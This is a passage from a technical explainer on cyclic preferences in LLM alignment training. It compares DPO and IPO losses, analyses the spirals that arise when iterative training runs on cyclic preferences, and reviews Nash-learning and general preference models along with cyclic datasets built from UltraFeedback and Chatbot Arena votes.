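|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.96c² | 0.04c² | 3% |
| 66.7% | 0.89c² | 0.11c² | 8% |
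| 80% | 0.64c² | 0.36c² | 28% |
| 90% | 0.36c² | 0.64c² | 53% |
| 100% | 0 | c² | 100% |

Inconsistency accounts for a larger share of the loss under IPO than under DPO for every cycle between the coin flip and complete certainty. Any claim about what percentage of the loss is due to cyclic preferences therefore needs to specify the loss function.

The two losses also differ in which preferences count as consistent. IPO has no inconsistency loss on a triple only if the three win margins sum to zero around the loop, so that the probabilities of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A add up to 1.5. Equivalently, A, B and C can be given scores such that each win probability equals 1/2 + τh, where h is the difference between the two scores. IPO's objective doesn't assume this linear model, but its loss can reach the noise floor only when the model holds.

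Data that follow the Bradley-Terry model generally violate this condition. The violation is negligible for the earlier triple with probabilities of 70%, 60% and 22.2%, where the inconsistency loss is 0.0002c², but it is large when preferences are strong. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 95% of the time each, so that under Bradley-Terry A beats C 99.7% of the time. DPO can fit these probabilities exactly, whereas IPO has an inconsistency loss of 0.072c², which is 36% of its total loss of 0.202c².

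On Xing's example, the margins around the loop are 0.197, 0.762 and −0.197. The cyclic part is a third of their sum, or 0.254. Subtracting it from each margin leaves A 0.056c below B. At τ = 0.1, IPO multiplies the ratio of B's probability to A's by 1.33, while DPO with β = 0.1 multiplies it by 3.4.

### A perfect ranking that IPO can't fit

The ranking A≻B, B≻C, A≻C has no cycle, and DPO can bring its loss as close to zero as one likes. IPO can't do this, because its loss is zero only when the gap is c on all three pairs. If A is c above B and B is c above C, then A is 2c above C.

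The best compromise has the same gap g between neighbours and minimises [2(g − c)² + (2g − c)²]/3. The solution is g = 2c/3, so the gap between A and C is 4c/3. Each pair misses its target by c/3, and the mean loss is c²/9. If annotators never compare A with C, the other two pairs can both meet their targets, so the loss is zero and the gap between A and C is 2c. Adding a label that A is better than C therefore reduces A's lead over C by a third.

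*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* proves the general result in Proposition 7. For n responses, the top response scores (n − 1)c above the bottom one when only neighbouring pairs are labelled. Adding every label that follows by transitivity reduces the gap to 2c(n − 1)/n. (The proposition writes the target c as τ⁻¹, without the factor of 2.) Fisch and colleagues regard this reduction as a defect, because evidence that A is better than C should increase confidence in that order.

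Fisch and colleagues tested the effect in a synthetic problem with three responses, comparing IPO with pessimistic DPO. This variant of DPO adds a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference policy to the trained policy, which keeps the gaps finite. They solved both optimisation problems with and without the extra label, over a range of regularisation strengths. Adding the label moved IPO's probabilities closer together but made no perceptible difference to pessimistic DPO's. With a uniform reference and c = 1, for instance, IPO's formula gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% without the label and 56%, 29% and 15% with it. They attribute the difference between the methods to the shape of the losses, since pessimistic DPO's penalty for overshooting a target doesn't grow quadratically.

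Under IPO's objective, the smaller gap between A and C is the optimal one. When annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the average win rates are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, and the closed form gives a gap of exactly 4c/3. The chain without A≻C can't come from independent draws, which would sometimes pair A with C, so the proof that connects the loss to the objective doesn't apply to it. Any two average win rates differ by less than 1, so the closed form never gives a gap as large as 2c, while minimizing the loss on a chain of four responses gives a gap of 3c.

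Sparse datasets pose a practical problem because two prompts whose responses have the same true ranking can end up with very different gaps, depending only on which pairs annotators happened to compare.

IPO fits longer rankings less well. With all pairs of n responses labelled, (n − 2)/(3n) of the initial loss remains, which is 11% for three responses, 27% for ten and close to a third for very long rankings. A high final IPO loss is therefore poor evidence of cyclic preferences.

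Repeated votes reveal the noise floor but don't solve this problem. The perfect ranking and the 2/3 cycle have the same inconsistency loss, c²/9, because IPO's targets are linear in the win probabilities. The sum of the targets around the loop from A to B to C and back to A is therefore the average of the individual annotators' sums. An annotator who always ranks the responses ABC, BCA or CAB has a sum of c, and one who always uses any of the other three orders has a sum of −c. Condorcet's three annotators each have a sum of c, so their pooled preferences have the same sum as a single annotator who always ranks ABC.

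## Repeated rounds of training on cyclic preferences

The results so far describe a single round of training. In iterative training, annotators compare responses generated by the latest policy, and those comparisons train the next policy. Developers may also replace the reference policy with the latest policy. On a symmetric cycle, one round leaves a uniform policy unchanged, but repeated rounds can magnify a small deviation from uniformity until the policy gives one response almost every time, then another.

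*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses this loop. It cites several studies in which iterative methods did better than training on a fixed dataset, and notes that widely used open-source software supports iterative training.

### A model of the loop

The paper's model has two settings, each between 0 and 1. The first, λ, is the share of sampled responses that come from the current policy π_t. The rest come from a fixed distribution π₀, so the sampling distribution is

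μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π₀.

The second, α, determines how closely the reference follows the current policy. With α = 0 the original reference stays in place, and with α = 1 the latest policy replaces it every round. IPO's closed form then gives the next policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp(w_t(y)/τ),

where w_t(y) is the average probability that y beats a draw from μ_t. The model covers one prompt with a fixed list of responses, and assumes that every round reaches the exact optimum for the true win probabilities.

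### From a small deviation to a spiral

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 1/2 + d, and set α = λ = 1. The current policy is then both the sampler and the reference, and the update multiplies each probability by exp(w(y)/τ) and rescales. Against the current policy, A's win rate is

w(A) = 1/2 + d·[π(B) − π(C)],

and the formulas for B and C follow by rotating the letters. If the policy is uniform, every win rate is 1/2 and nothing changes.

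Now let the policy be slightly off uniform, with π(A) = 1/3 + δ_A and so on, where the three deviations sum to zero. Near 1/3, a small change in log probability changes the probability by a third as much. To first order, the next deviation of A is therefore

δ_A + (d/3τ)·(δ_B − δ_C).

The three added terms form a vector at right angles to the vector of deviations, and √3·d/(3τ) times as long. By Pythagoras' theorem, each round multiplies the size of the deviation by

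√(1 + d²/(3τ²)),

which is greater than 1 for every τ. The direction also rotates, by an angle whose tangent is d/(√3·τ). If A is too common, C gains because it beats A. B then gains on C, and A on B.

A larger τ slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. On the cycle with win probabilities of 2/3, where d is 1/6, setting τ = 0.1 makes the deviation grow by a factor of 1.39 per round and complete a turn in about eight rounds. With τ = 1, the deviation grows by 0.5% per round and takes about 65 rounds to complete a turn.

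The approximation fails once the deviations are large, so the table uses the exact update with τ = 0.1. A, B and C are the only possible responses, and the starting policy is twice as likely to give A as B or C, like the reference in the earlier examples. After the start, the table shows only the rounds at which the leading response's probability peaks.

| Round | A | B | C | Response with the highest win rate against the policy |
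|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | C, 54.2% |
| 3 | 13% | 16% | 70% | B, 59.5% |
| 6 | 5% | 88% | 7% | A, 63.5% |
| 11 | 96% | 0.7% | 3% | C, 65.9% |
| 16 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 99% | B, 66.4% |

The policy's KL divergence from the uniform distribution rises every round, so the policy never returns to uniform. Before rescaling, the three log probabilities change by (w(y) − 1/2)/τ. These changes add up to zero, so the average log probability of the three responses stays the same. A policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so the average of w(y) − 1/2 under the policy is also zero. By Jensen's inequality, the three probabilities therefore sum to more than 1 before rescaling, unless the policy is uniform. Rescaling them to sum to 1 lowers the average log probability, which raises the divergence.

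Game theorists call this update Hedge or multiplicative weights. *On algorithmically boosting fixed-point computations* (2023) states that in rock-paper-scissors the divergence grows without limit from any non-uniform policy that gives all three options some probability. The paper claims this for any sequence of positive step sizes (here, 1/τ). The claim is true for a fixed step size, but steps that shrink fast enough move the policy only a finite distance. Random noise doesn't remove the problem, since a stochastic version of the update concentrates around strategies that always choose the same option (*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, 2021).

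No single policy in the table can represent the cyclic preferences, but the order in which the responses take the lead does reflect them.

### Settings that stop the spiral

In general, the growth factor is √(α² + d²λ²/(3τ²)). According to Proposition 12 of *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, when π₀ and the original reference are uniform and this factor exceeds 1, policies that start near the uniform policy oscillate and don't converge to it. A full refresh (α = 1) is therefore unstable for every τ, as long as some samples come from the current policy.

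Theorem 13 gives a condition for convergence from any starting policy:

α + (λ/2τ)·‖P − 1/2‖ < 1,

where ‖P − 1/2‖ is the spectral norm of the table of win probabilities after subtracting 1/2 from every entry. On the symmetric cycle the norm is √3·d. The two results leave a gap, shown here for the 2/3 cycle with λ = 1.

| Reference refresh α | Uniform policy is unstable if τ is below | Theorem 13 guarantees convergence if τ is above |
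|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.096 | 0.144 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.289 |
| 0.9 | 0.221 | 1.44 |
| 1 | any value | no value |

Between the two thresholds, small deviations from uniform die out, but the theorem doesn't rule out other behaviour from starting points far from uniform. Taking half the samples from a fixed uniform distribution halves every threshold.

For three responses, the norm depends only on how far the win probabilities are from 1/2, not on which response wins each pair. It is 0.289 both for the 2/3 cycle and for a consistent ranking in which the better response wins each pair two thirds of the time. A developer therefore can't use the norm to tell whether preferences are cyclic, although the paper describes it as a measure of the part of the preferences that can cause cycling.

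When preferences are strongly transitive rather than cyclic, repeated training with α = 1 converges to a policy that gives only the top response (Theorem 14). With α < 1, the policy keeps some probability on the other responses.

### The same loop with DPO

DPO has no closed form, so Appendix D of the paper defines the next policy through the best Bradley-Terry fit to comparisons drawn from μ_t. Near even odds, the slope of σ is 1/4. A difference in average win rate therefore becomes a difference four times as large in implicit reward, and the growth factor is

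√(α² + 16d²λ²/(3β²)),

where β is DPO's usual coefficient. (The paper uses β for its inverse.) Near uniform, DPO with β = 0.4 behaves like IPO with τ = 0.1. At β = 0.1, with α = λ = 1, a deviation on the 2/3 cycle quadruples every round.

Theorem 34 guarantees convergence for DPO under some settings, but they are far from normal practice. The condition is

α + λ/(β·m²·s) < 1,

where m is (1 − λ) times the smallest probability in π₀, and s is the slope of σ at the widest reward gap that the loop can produce. The slope is at most 1/4. With three responses, a uniform π₀, λ = 1/2 and α = 0, the condition requires β to be above 72, whereas the linear calculation for the 2/3 cycle finds the uniform policy stable for any β above 0.19. The theorem gives no guarantee at all when every sample comes from the current policy.

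The paper partly attributes erratic DPO runs to how hard this condition is to meet. But the condition is sufficient for stability, not necessary, so a loop that fails it can still be stable. The factor of four is a more direct reason to expect DPO to be less stable than IPO when their coefficients are equal.

### Simulations on HelpSteer scores

The paper's experiments use HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset of 35,331 responses with human scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers built 7,497 cases with four responses each. For each pair of responses, they picked one of the five qualities at random and set the win probability to σ of the score difference, so a one-point lead gives a 73% chance of winning. They kept only the 118 cases whose tables of win probabilities were cyclic and the 4,924 whose tables were strongly transitive.

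The scores come from people, but the cycles come from the random choice of quality. Using the same quality for all pairs would give Bradley-Terry preferences, which have no cycles. The experiments therefore test how the loop behaves on irregular cycles, not how often annotators have cyclic preferences.

The researchers ran IPO's update for 3,000 rounds on each table, starting from a uniform policy, and measured how much each response's probability varied over the later rounds. Average variation rose with both α and λ/τ, although it differed greatly between tables. For DPO it rose with λ/β but hardly changed with α. The growth factors may explain this difference, since α² is at most 1 under both methods, while the other term is 16 times as large under DPO when the coefficients are equal.

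One reported example doesn't match the theory. It has three responses in a cycle, each beating the next 73% of the time, and a fourth that loses to two of them and ties with the third. The paper reports lasting oscillation at α = 0.45 with λ/τ = 8, and at α = 0.9 with λ/τ = 0.4. But at the second setting, small deviations from any fixed point shrink by at least 9% per round. Setting λ/τ = 4 would produce the oscillation, so 0.4 may be a misprint.

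The researchers also replaced the exact win probabilities with estimates from five simulated labels per pair. The oscillations persisted, but their timing differed between runs, so averaging the runs partly cancelled them. An averaged training curve can therefore look steady even when every individual run oscillates.

None of these experiments trained a language model. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) trained language models for three rounds with several iterative methods, and some scores went down as well as up. For one method, INPO, the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark fell from 52.4% after the second round to 50.8% after the third. Benchmark scores can fall for many reasons, and three rounds would cover less than half a turn even in the fast IPO example above, so this drop isn't evidence of a spiral.

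### What an equilibrium method looks for

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies, each trained to give responses that annotators prefer to the other's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium policy, or minimax winner, which wins at least half the time on average against any opponent.

In the symmetric cycle, the only equilibrium is the uniform mixture, against which every response wins half the time. Against any other policy, the three win rates average 1/2 but are not all equal, so at least one response wins more than half the time. The last column of the table of rounds measures this weakness. By round 16, always answering B would win 66.4% of comparisons with the policy, close to the maximum of 66.7%.

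One round of DPO on equally weighted pairs returns the reference policy, which is the equilibrium only if the reference happens to be uniform.

In practice, equilibrium methods usually keep a KL penalty. The regularised equilibrium satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(w(y)/T),

where w(y) is the win rate against π itself and T is the weight on the penalty. On the 2/3 cycle with a reference of 50%, 25% and 25%, the solution is 42%, 23% and 35% at T = 0.1, and 33.5%, 31.9% and 34.6% at T = 0.01. Unlike DPO's solution, it approaches uniform as the penalty weakens.

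The iterative IPO loop has the same fixed points. When λ = 1 and α < 1, setting π_{t+1} = π_t in the update gives the regularised equilibrium with T = τ(1 − α). If the loop converges, it therefore converges to such an equilibrium.

This also qualifies the paper's advice to stabilise the loop by lowering α, which holds when τ is fixed but can fail when the target T is fixed instead. For example, on the 2/3 cycle with a uniform reference and T = 0.05, deviations grow by a factor of 1.92 per round with α = 0 and τ = 0.05, but shrink by 8% per round with α = 0.9 and τ = 0.5. The equilibrium is the same in both cases. A reference that follows the policy closely can therefore help stabilise the loop if each update is small enough.

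Convergence guarantees for equilibrium methods cover either the latest policy or the average of all the policies so far. Under last-iterate convergence, which *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) defines formally, the latest policy approaches the equilibrium. Older results mostly concern the average, which can approach the equilibrium even when the latest policy doesn't. For example, the first 16 policies of the spiral (rounds 0 to 15) average 41%, 26% and 33%, although several of them give one response more than 80% of the time. To use the average, developers would have to keep the old models and sample among them, or train a new model to imitate the mixture.

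*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the last iterate of Nash-MD, in which the opponent is a mixture of the current and reference policies, converges to the regularised equilibrium. Another method it covers compares responses with a prediction of the opponent's next policy, which removes the rotation. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves convergence only for the average policy of DSPPO, a self-play method whose preference model changes during training.

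Liu and colleagues prove that as the KL penalty approaches zero, the equilibrium mixes responses if and only if no single response beats all the others by majority. In Xing's example, A beats each of B and C 60% of the time, so the equilibrium without the KL penalty is always to answer A, even though one round of DPO or IPO with equal sampling ranks B first.

Repeated training also leads to A. With α = λ = 1 and τ = 0.1, IPO goes from uniform to 41% for A and 55% for B after one round, then to 63% for A and 37% for B after two. C loses so many comparisons that it almost disappears from the samples, so B no longer gets the wins over C that had put it ahead. Whether this is an improvement again depends on whether the annotators overlooked A's advantages. If they did, the loop has corrected an error. If 40% of them really rank A last, it has removed the compromise that most of them could accept.

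### Whether a policy needs to represent the cycle

An equilibrium policy also gives each response a single implicit reward, so its rewards can't represent a cycle either. In the symmetric cycle with a uniform reference, these rewards are all equal, whether each response beats the next 51% or 99% of the time.

This loss of information does no harm when generating responses. A policy only specifies how often to give each response, and no opponent can beat the equilibrium policy on average. The win probabilities matter during training, but Nash learning can store them in a separate preference model that takes both responses as input and predicts the winner.

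A guarantee against the best opponent may be of little use to users, since they don't play against the model. In Condorcet's example, another reason to prefer the uniform mixture is that it gives all three annotators a response with the same average rank, 2. With the 50%, 25%, 25% policy, the annotator who ranks the responses ABC gets an average rank of 1.75, while the one who ranks them BCA gets 2.25.

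The loss does matter if developers reuse the policy's implicit reward as a judge, for example to filter new responses or choose the best of several. In the symmetric cycle, that judge would score every pair as a tie.

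## Cyclic data built from UltraFeedback

A preference model that isn't limited to one score per response can represent a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* tests such models on two datasets whose labels form cycles by design. One has the labels A≻B, B≻C and C≻A for each prompt, and the other adds a fourth response, D, that beats all three. A scalar reward, including DPO's implicit reward, can get at most two of three comparisons right on the first dataset and five of six on the second.

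### How the labels come to form a cycle

Both datasets use UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt, each rated for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The researchers select three of these qualities and look for three responses where A beats B on one quality, B beats C on another, and C beats A on the third. This gives the labels A≻B, B≻C and C≻A. For the second dataset, they add the remaining response, D, if it beats the other three on all the selected qualities, which gives the labels D≻A, D≻B and D≻C.

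The construction follows *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which presents four cyclic datasets of 216 to 363 instances, each leaving out one of the four qualities. The paper also lists the ratings of three responses to a request for the history of the Mississippi Arts Center.

| Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
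| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.50 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.25 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.25 |

A beats B on honesty, B beats C on truthfulness, and C beats A on helpfulness. But the same three qualities also give the reverse cycle, because A beats C on honesty, C beats B on helpfulness, and B beats A on truthfulness. The cycle's direction depends only on which quality the researcher assigns to each pair.

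Zhang and colleagues present this example as a cycle that occurs without any change of criteria, and suggest why different evaluators might hold each of the three preferences. They report no votes from such evaluators, and the ratings don't support the claim. Each response has one rating per quality, so the ratings on any single quality can't form a cycle. The average ratings give the order C, A, B. If we compare each pair by counting the qualities on which each response is rated higher, C beats both A and B, and A and B tie.

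### The best a scalar reward can do

On the cycle alone, mean loss is lowest when all three responses are tied, at log 2 (about 0.693). An order such as A, B, C reaches the maximum possible accuracy of 66.7%.

With the fourth response, the mean loss is

L = [f(u_DA) + f(u_DB) + f(u_DC) + f(u_AB) + f(u_BC) + f(u_CA)] / 6,

where f is again the loss on one comparison. The last three terms come from the cycle, so they add up to at least 3 log 2. The first three are always positive but shrink towards zero as D's reward grows. The loss is therefore always greater than (3 log 2)/6, which is half of log 2, or 0.347. If A, B and C have equal rewards and D leads them by g, the loss is [f(g) + log 2]/2. This is 0.503 for a lead of 1, 0.371 for a lead of 3 and 0.350 for a lead of 5. No finite lead reaches the limit, because no response ever beats D.

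In the limit, the reward ranks D correctly in all three of its comparisons and ties the other three. Counting each tie as half right gives an accuracy of (3 + 1.5)/6, or 75%. The average is also 75% if small random differences in reward decide the order of A, B and C for each prompt. Three of the six possible orders get two of the cyclic comparisons right and the other three get one, for an average of 1.5 out of three.

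| Dataset | Lowest mean loss | Accuracy with A, B and C tied | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 0.693 | 50% | 66.7% |
| Cycle with a dominant response | 0.347 (limit) | 75% | 83.3% |

As on the cycle alone, the highest accuracy requires only slightly more loss. Gaps of 0.1 between A and B and between B and C raise the limiting loss from 0.347 to 0.348.

The second dataset is much less of a problem for a DPO policy than you would expect from its remaining loss. Among these four responses, the policy ends up giving D almost every time, as an equilibrium method with no KL penalty would. The unresolved cycle would matter mainly to someone using the implicit reward to compare A, B and C.

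### What happened in training

Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and their own General Preference Model (GPM) for 50 epochs on each of their four cyclic datasets, starting from Gemma-2B-it, a language model with 2 billion parameters. The Bradley-Terry model reached accuracies of 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%, while GPM reached 100% on all four.

Zhang and colleagues liken the Bradley-Terry model to a random guess, but this fits only the third dataset. The other three results are closer to the 66.7% ceiling than to 50%. If the test pairs make up complete cycles and no scores are tied, an accuracy of 62.4% means that the model got two comparisons right in 87% of the cycles and one right in the rest. It could do this without learning much about the preferences, because its training loss is almost flat around a tie and very small score differences can decide which comparisons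 count as correct. The scores also keep moving because each training batch contains only one comparison.

GPM's 100% accuracy also does not show that it can predict cycles among new responses. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on the training dataset, although they say the comparison pairs were different. The result is best read as a test of which preferences each kind of model can fit.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* compares GPM with its own Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), which adds a scalar reward to GPM's score. On the dataset with a dominant response, it reports that accuracy rises in two stages, first from about 50% to about 75% as the models learn that D is best, then to 100% as they learn the cycle. HRC completed the first stage faster and reached a higher final accuracy than a four-dimensional GPM, while a two-dimensional GPM failed to learn the cycle. The paper does not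 report each model's final accuracy separately.

This second experiment included neither a Bradley-Terry model nor DPO, but the 75% at the end of the first stage is exactly what a scalar reward would score at its lowest loss. Further training on the cycle would not improve a scalar reward, whereas HRC and the larger GPM could still improve.

### A score based on angles

GPM gives each response a vector instead of a single number. In the two-dimensional version, A has coordinates (a₁, a₂), B has coordinates (b₁, b₂), and the log odds of A over B are

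s_AB = a₂b₁ − a₁b₂.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) writes the score in this form and traces the idea to older theories of choice that allow intransitive preferences. Swapping the two responses changes only the score's sign (it is skew-symmetric), so the two win probabilities always add up to 1.

The formula also has a geometric meaning. It equals the distance of A from the origin, times the distance of B, times the sine of the angle from B to A. Put A at 240°, B at 120° and C at 0° on a circle of radius 1. A is then 120° ahead of B, B is 120° ahead of C, and C is 120° ahead of A, because going on from 240° by another 120° completes the circle. Each score is

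sin 120° = 0.866,

so every response beats the next with probability 70%, and the cycle sum is 2.60 instead of zero.

Multiplying every score by 0.80 exactly reproduces the Condorcet cycle with win probabilities of 2/3. A larger multiplier fits hard labels. Zhang and colleagues multiply scores by 10 in the loss, which would reduce the mean loss on these three points to about 0.0002.

Bradley-Terry is a special case of this model. If each response A has coordinates (1, r(A)), where r(A) is its reward, the score becomes r(A) − r(B). All the points then lie on a vertical line to one side of the origin, so their angles from the origin span less than 180 degrees. The response with the larger angle always wins, which gives a ranking. A cycle requires points that surround the origin.

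GPM computes each response's vector separately from its opponent's, so comparing K responses takes K passes through the network. Its prediction also doesn't depend on the order of the two responses. A model that reads both responses together can also represent cycles, but it needs a separate pass for each pair, and its prediction may change when the responses swap places.

Two dimensions are enough to represent any win probabilities among three responses if the vectors can vary in length. Larger sets may need more planes, and GPM adds up the scores from all of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that for an even number n of responses, n dimensions can reproduce any table of log odds. In their implementation, each vector has length 1, and the network learns to weight each plane based on the prompt.

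The angles may also explain why learning has two stages. If the vectors for a prompt's responses start close together, the sine of the angle between two of them is nearly equal to the angle, so GPM behaves almost like a scalar reward model with the angle as the reward. It can move D ahead of the others straight away, but it has to spread A, B and C around the circle to learn the cycle. Neither paper tests this explanation.

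### Adding a dominant response

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* objects that GPM can't always represent a response D that beats every member of a cycle. This is certainly true in two dimensions, because D beats only the responses less than 180° behind it, and the members of a cycle never all fit within a half circle. A two-dimensional GPM can therefore get at most five of the six comparisons right, the same maximum as a scalar reward. This is consistent with the GPM's failure in the experiment.

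Four dimensions are enough for this dataset. The paper's construction places A, B and C around a circle in the first plane and D at its centre, where D's score against each of them is zero. In the second plane, A, B and C share one point and D is 90° ahead of them, so this plane adds nothing to the scores within the cycle and gives D a score of 1 against each member.

Theorem 4.7 in the paper claims more broadly that, for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle allows no dominant response. The proof places the members of the cycle at the same angles in every plane. D's scores against them then follow a sine wave around the circle, so with enough members some scores must be negative. But this rules out a dominant response only for that placement. The four-dimensional construction, with a suitable radius, gives the same win probabilities within the cycle and still allows D to be dominant.

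A version of the claim holds if the model must reproduce the exact win probabilities. Suppose five responses are arranged in a circle and each beats the next two 70% of the time. Reproducing the full table of log odds takes four dimensions. Because each response's log odds against the others sum to zero, the five vectors must also sum to zero. Any sixth response's scores against the five then sum to zero, so it can't beat them all, though it could with two more dimensions. If the model only has to predict the winner of each pair, four dimensions are enough for the five responses and a sixth that beats them all.

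The paper's remedy is to add the difference between two scalar rewards:

s_AB = r(A) − r(B) + (GPM's score for A over B).

A dominant response can then beat the others by having a higher reward. In the earlier example, if D has the same position on the circle as A and a reward 1 higher than the other three, it scores 1 against A, 1.87 against B and 0.13 against C. D therefore beats all three, and the scores within the cycle stay the same.

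Since a scalar reward is a special case of GPM, HRC with a two-dimensional cyclic term is equivalent to a restricted four-dimensional GPM. An unrestricted four-dimensional GPM can therefore represent every preference that HRC can. The unrestricted model's lower accuracy on the dominant-response data suggests that it is harder to train, and that HRC's separate reward makes training easier.

The two terms don't necessarily separate the potential and cyclic parts of the preferences. GPM's score is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero over the responses. After training HRC on an ordinary preference dataset, the researchers found an average vector of about (0.13, −0.51), more than half as long as a single vector. They acknowledge that the cyclic term may therefore have learned part of the overall ranking.

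### Where the remaining loss comes from

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, both models start from the same language model and train on the same cyclic preferences, but only the scalar reward model fails to fit them. Its remaining loss therefore comes from the form of a scalar reward, not from the network's ability to read the responses.

The labels contain no noise because applying the same rule to the same ratings always produces the same labels. The noise floor is therefore zero, and all of the scalar reward's minimum loss is inconsistency loss. A model's fit to the labels doesn't by itself show that they are noise-free, since a flexible model trained for 50 epochs on a few hundred examples might also memorise random labels.

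Much of this inconsistency arises because the prompt omits the quality each label is based on. If the prompt named that quality, for example honesty in one comparison and truthfulness in another, each version of the prompt would have only one of the three cyclic comparisons. The cycle would disappear, and a DPO policy could fit every label.

The datasets also don't show that people's preferences form such cycles. If the ratings on three qualities were independent and had no ties, judging each pair by a different quality would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, the same rate as coin flips. The researchers kept the triples that formed cycles.

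GPM's results on ordinary benchmarks aren't evidence of natural cycles either. Each item in RewardBench, a test of reward models, pairs a better response with a worse one, so a scalar reward could in principle get every item right. Zhang and colleagues report RewardBench scores of 80.3% for a two-dimensional GPM and 74.9% for Bradley-Terry, both based on Gemma-2B-it. The HRC paper reports 81.0% and 79.8% after retraining both models on a version of the same data. Most of GPM's original advantage disappeared because the Bradley-Terry model did better.

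## Cycles in human preference data

In the UltraFeedback experiments, researchers created cycles by switching the criterion between comparisons. Ordinary preference data often can't contain a cycle, because of how developers collect the comparisons. In human votes between language models, Xing found a cyclic component that was statistically significant but added very little to the loss.

### When a DPO dataset can contain a cycle

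DPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons can't form a cycle if each prompt has just one pair of responses, as in the public datasets that Hu and colleagues mention. An unrestricted policy can then match every win probability, however much the annotators' standards vary from prompt to prompt. Contradictory votes on one pair add label noise but don't create a cycle.

Labels on similar prompts can still conflict in practice. Suppose annotators see three paraphrases of a prompt and label A≻B under the first, B≻C under the second and C≻A under the third. A policy can fit all three labels by scoring the responses differently under each wording. But if it gives each response the same score under all three wordings, its mean loss can't fall below log 2, as with three comparisons under a single prompt.

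A cycle under one prompt requires at least three responses, enough comparisons to close a loop, and labels that don't all come from a single ranking or rating scale. If one annotator ranks eight responses, developers can derive 28 pairs from the ranking. The comparison graph then has 21 independent loops, but none is a cycle because every label agrees with the ranking. Labels that always favour the response with the higher rating can't form a cycle either. Cycles become possible when annotators judge each pair separately, or when developers pool several annotators' rankings, as in Condorcet's paradox.

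It is unclear how many preference datasets meet these conditions. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) says that developers in many settings sample several responses to each prompt and rank them by human judgment, by running code or by heuristics, but it gives no figures.

### Training on a graph that has no cycles

*Beyond Pairs* introduces GraphDPO, a variant of DPO that trains on all of a prompt's responses together. It sorts the responses into levels of quality and draws an arrow from each response to every response at a lower level. Because arrows lead only to lower levels, the graph can't contain a cycle.

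The loss for response i is

−s(i) + log Σ e^(s(k)),

where s is DPO's implicit reward and the sum runs over i and all the responses below it. This is the negative log probability of choosing i as the best of that set. With only two responses, it is the DPO loss.

GraphDPO excludes cycles when it builds the graph, but its loss could still be computed on a cyclic graph, with no special handling of the cycle. Given A≻B, B≻C and C≻A, each response has an arrow to one other, so the three losses are the same as DPO's and their mean is again at least log 2.

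In the experiments, the levels came from automatic checks. On two mathematics benchmarks, each answer was either right or wrong, so there were at most two levels. On APPS, a programming benchmark, the level was the share of hidden tests that a program passed. When the untrained model wrote eight programs for each APPS prompt, the programs fell into three or more levels on only 17.8% of prompts.

GraphDPO scored 72.9% on APPS without reference solutions, compared with 68.4% for DPO. The DPO baseline trained only on the best and worst of the eight programs, so this improvement isn't evidence about cycles. Liu, Sun and colleagues did not test noisy human preferences. If pairwise human votes formed a cycle, developers would have to overrule some of them, for example with Kemeny's rule, before sorting the responses into levels.

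### Votes between language models

Chatbot Arena has enough repeated votes to separate cyclic preferences from noise, although the votes compare language models, not responses to a single prompt. Xing started with 57,477 votes on 64 models, dropped the 31% that were ties, and kept only the pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group contained 32 models, 74 compared pairs and 15,001 votes, and its comparison graph had 43 independent loops.

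Xing split the log odds into a potential part and a cyclic part, and found that the cyclic part made up 4.2% of their weighted sum of squares. Some of this would appear even if a scalar reward were exactly right, because each win rate comes from a limited number of votes. To measure that effect, Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model, used it to generate 2,000 artificial sets of votes, and repeated the calculation on each. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across these sets and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

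The best scalar fit's loss is 0.0034 bits (0.0024 nats) per comparison higher than that of the observed win rates. More than half of this difference is noise. Twice the number of votes times the difference in nats gives a test statistic of 70.6, and noise alone would give about 43, one for each independent loop. The remaining 27.6 corresponds to an inconsistency loss of about 0.0013 bits (0.0009 nats). A symmetric cycle in which each response beats the next 52.1% of the time has the same inconsistency loss. The cycle with win probabilities of 2/3 has about 60 times as much.

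A cyclic part of this size is hard to detect. Even someone who already knew the true win probabilities would need about 3,300 votes for the data to favour those probabilities over the best scalar reward by 20 to 1.

The Arena analysis doesn't identify any particular cycle. The most extreme sum around three models was about three standard errors from zero, which Xing considers unremarkable given how many triangles there were. A nonzero cycle sum also doesn't imply a majority cycle.

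The cyclic share remained significant with minimums of 50 and 200 votes per pair (p = 0.046 and 0.008), but the result also depends on how ties are treated. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06, and the share was not significant when pairs with few votes were included. If ties were equally common for every pair, counting them this way would shrink log odds near zero by 31% and roughly halve the squared cyclic part. Standard DPO has no label for a tie, so developers who drop ties train on the version of the data with the larger cyclic part.

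### Why cycles between models need not affect DPO

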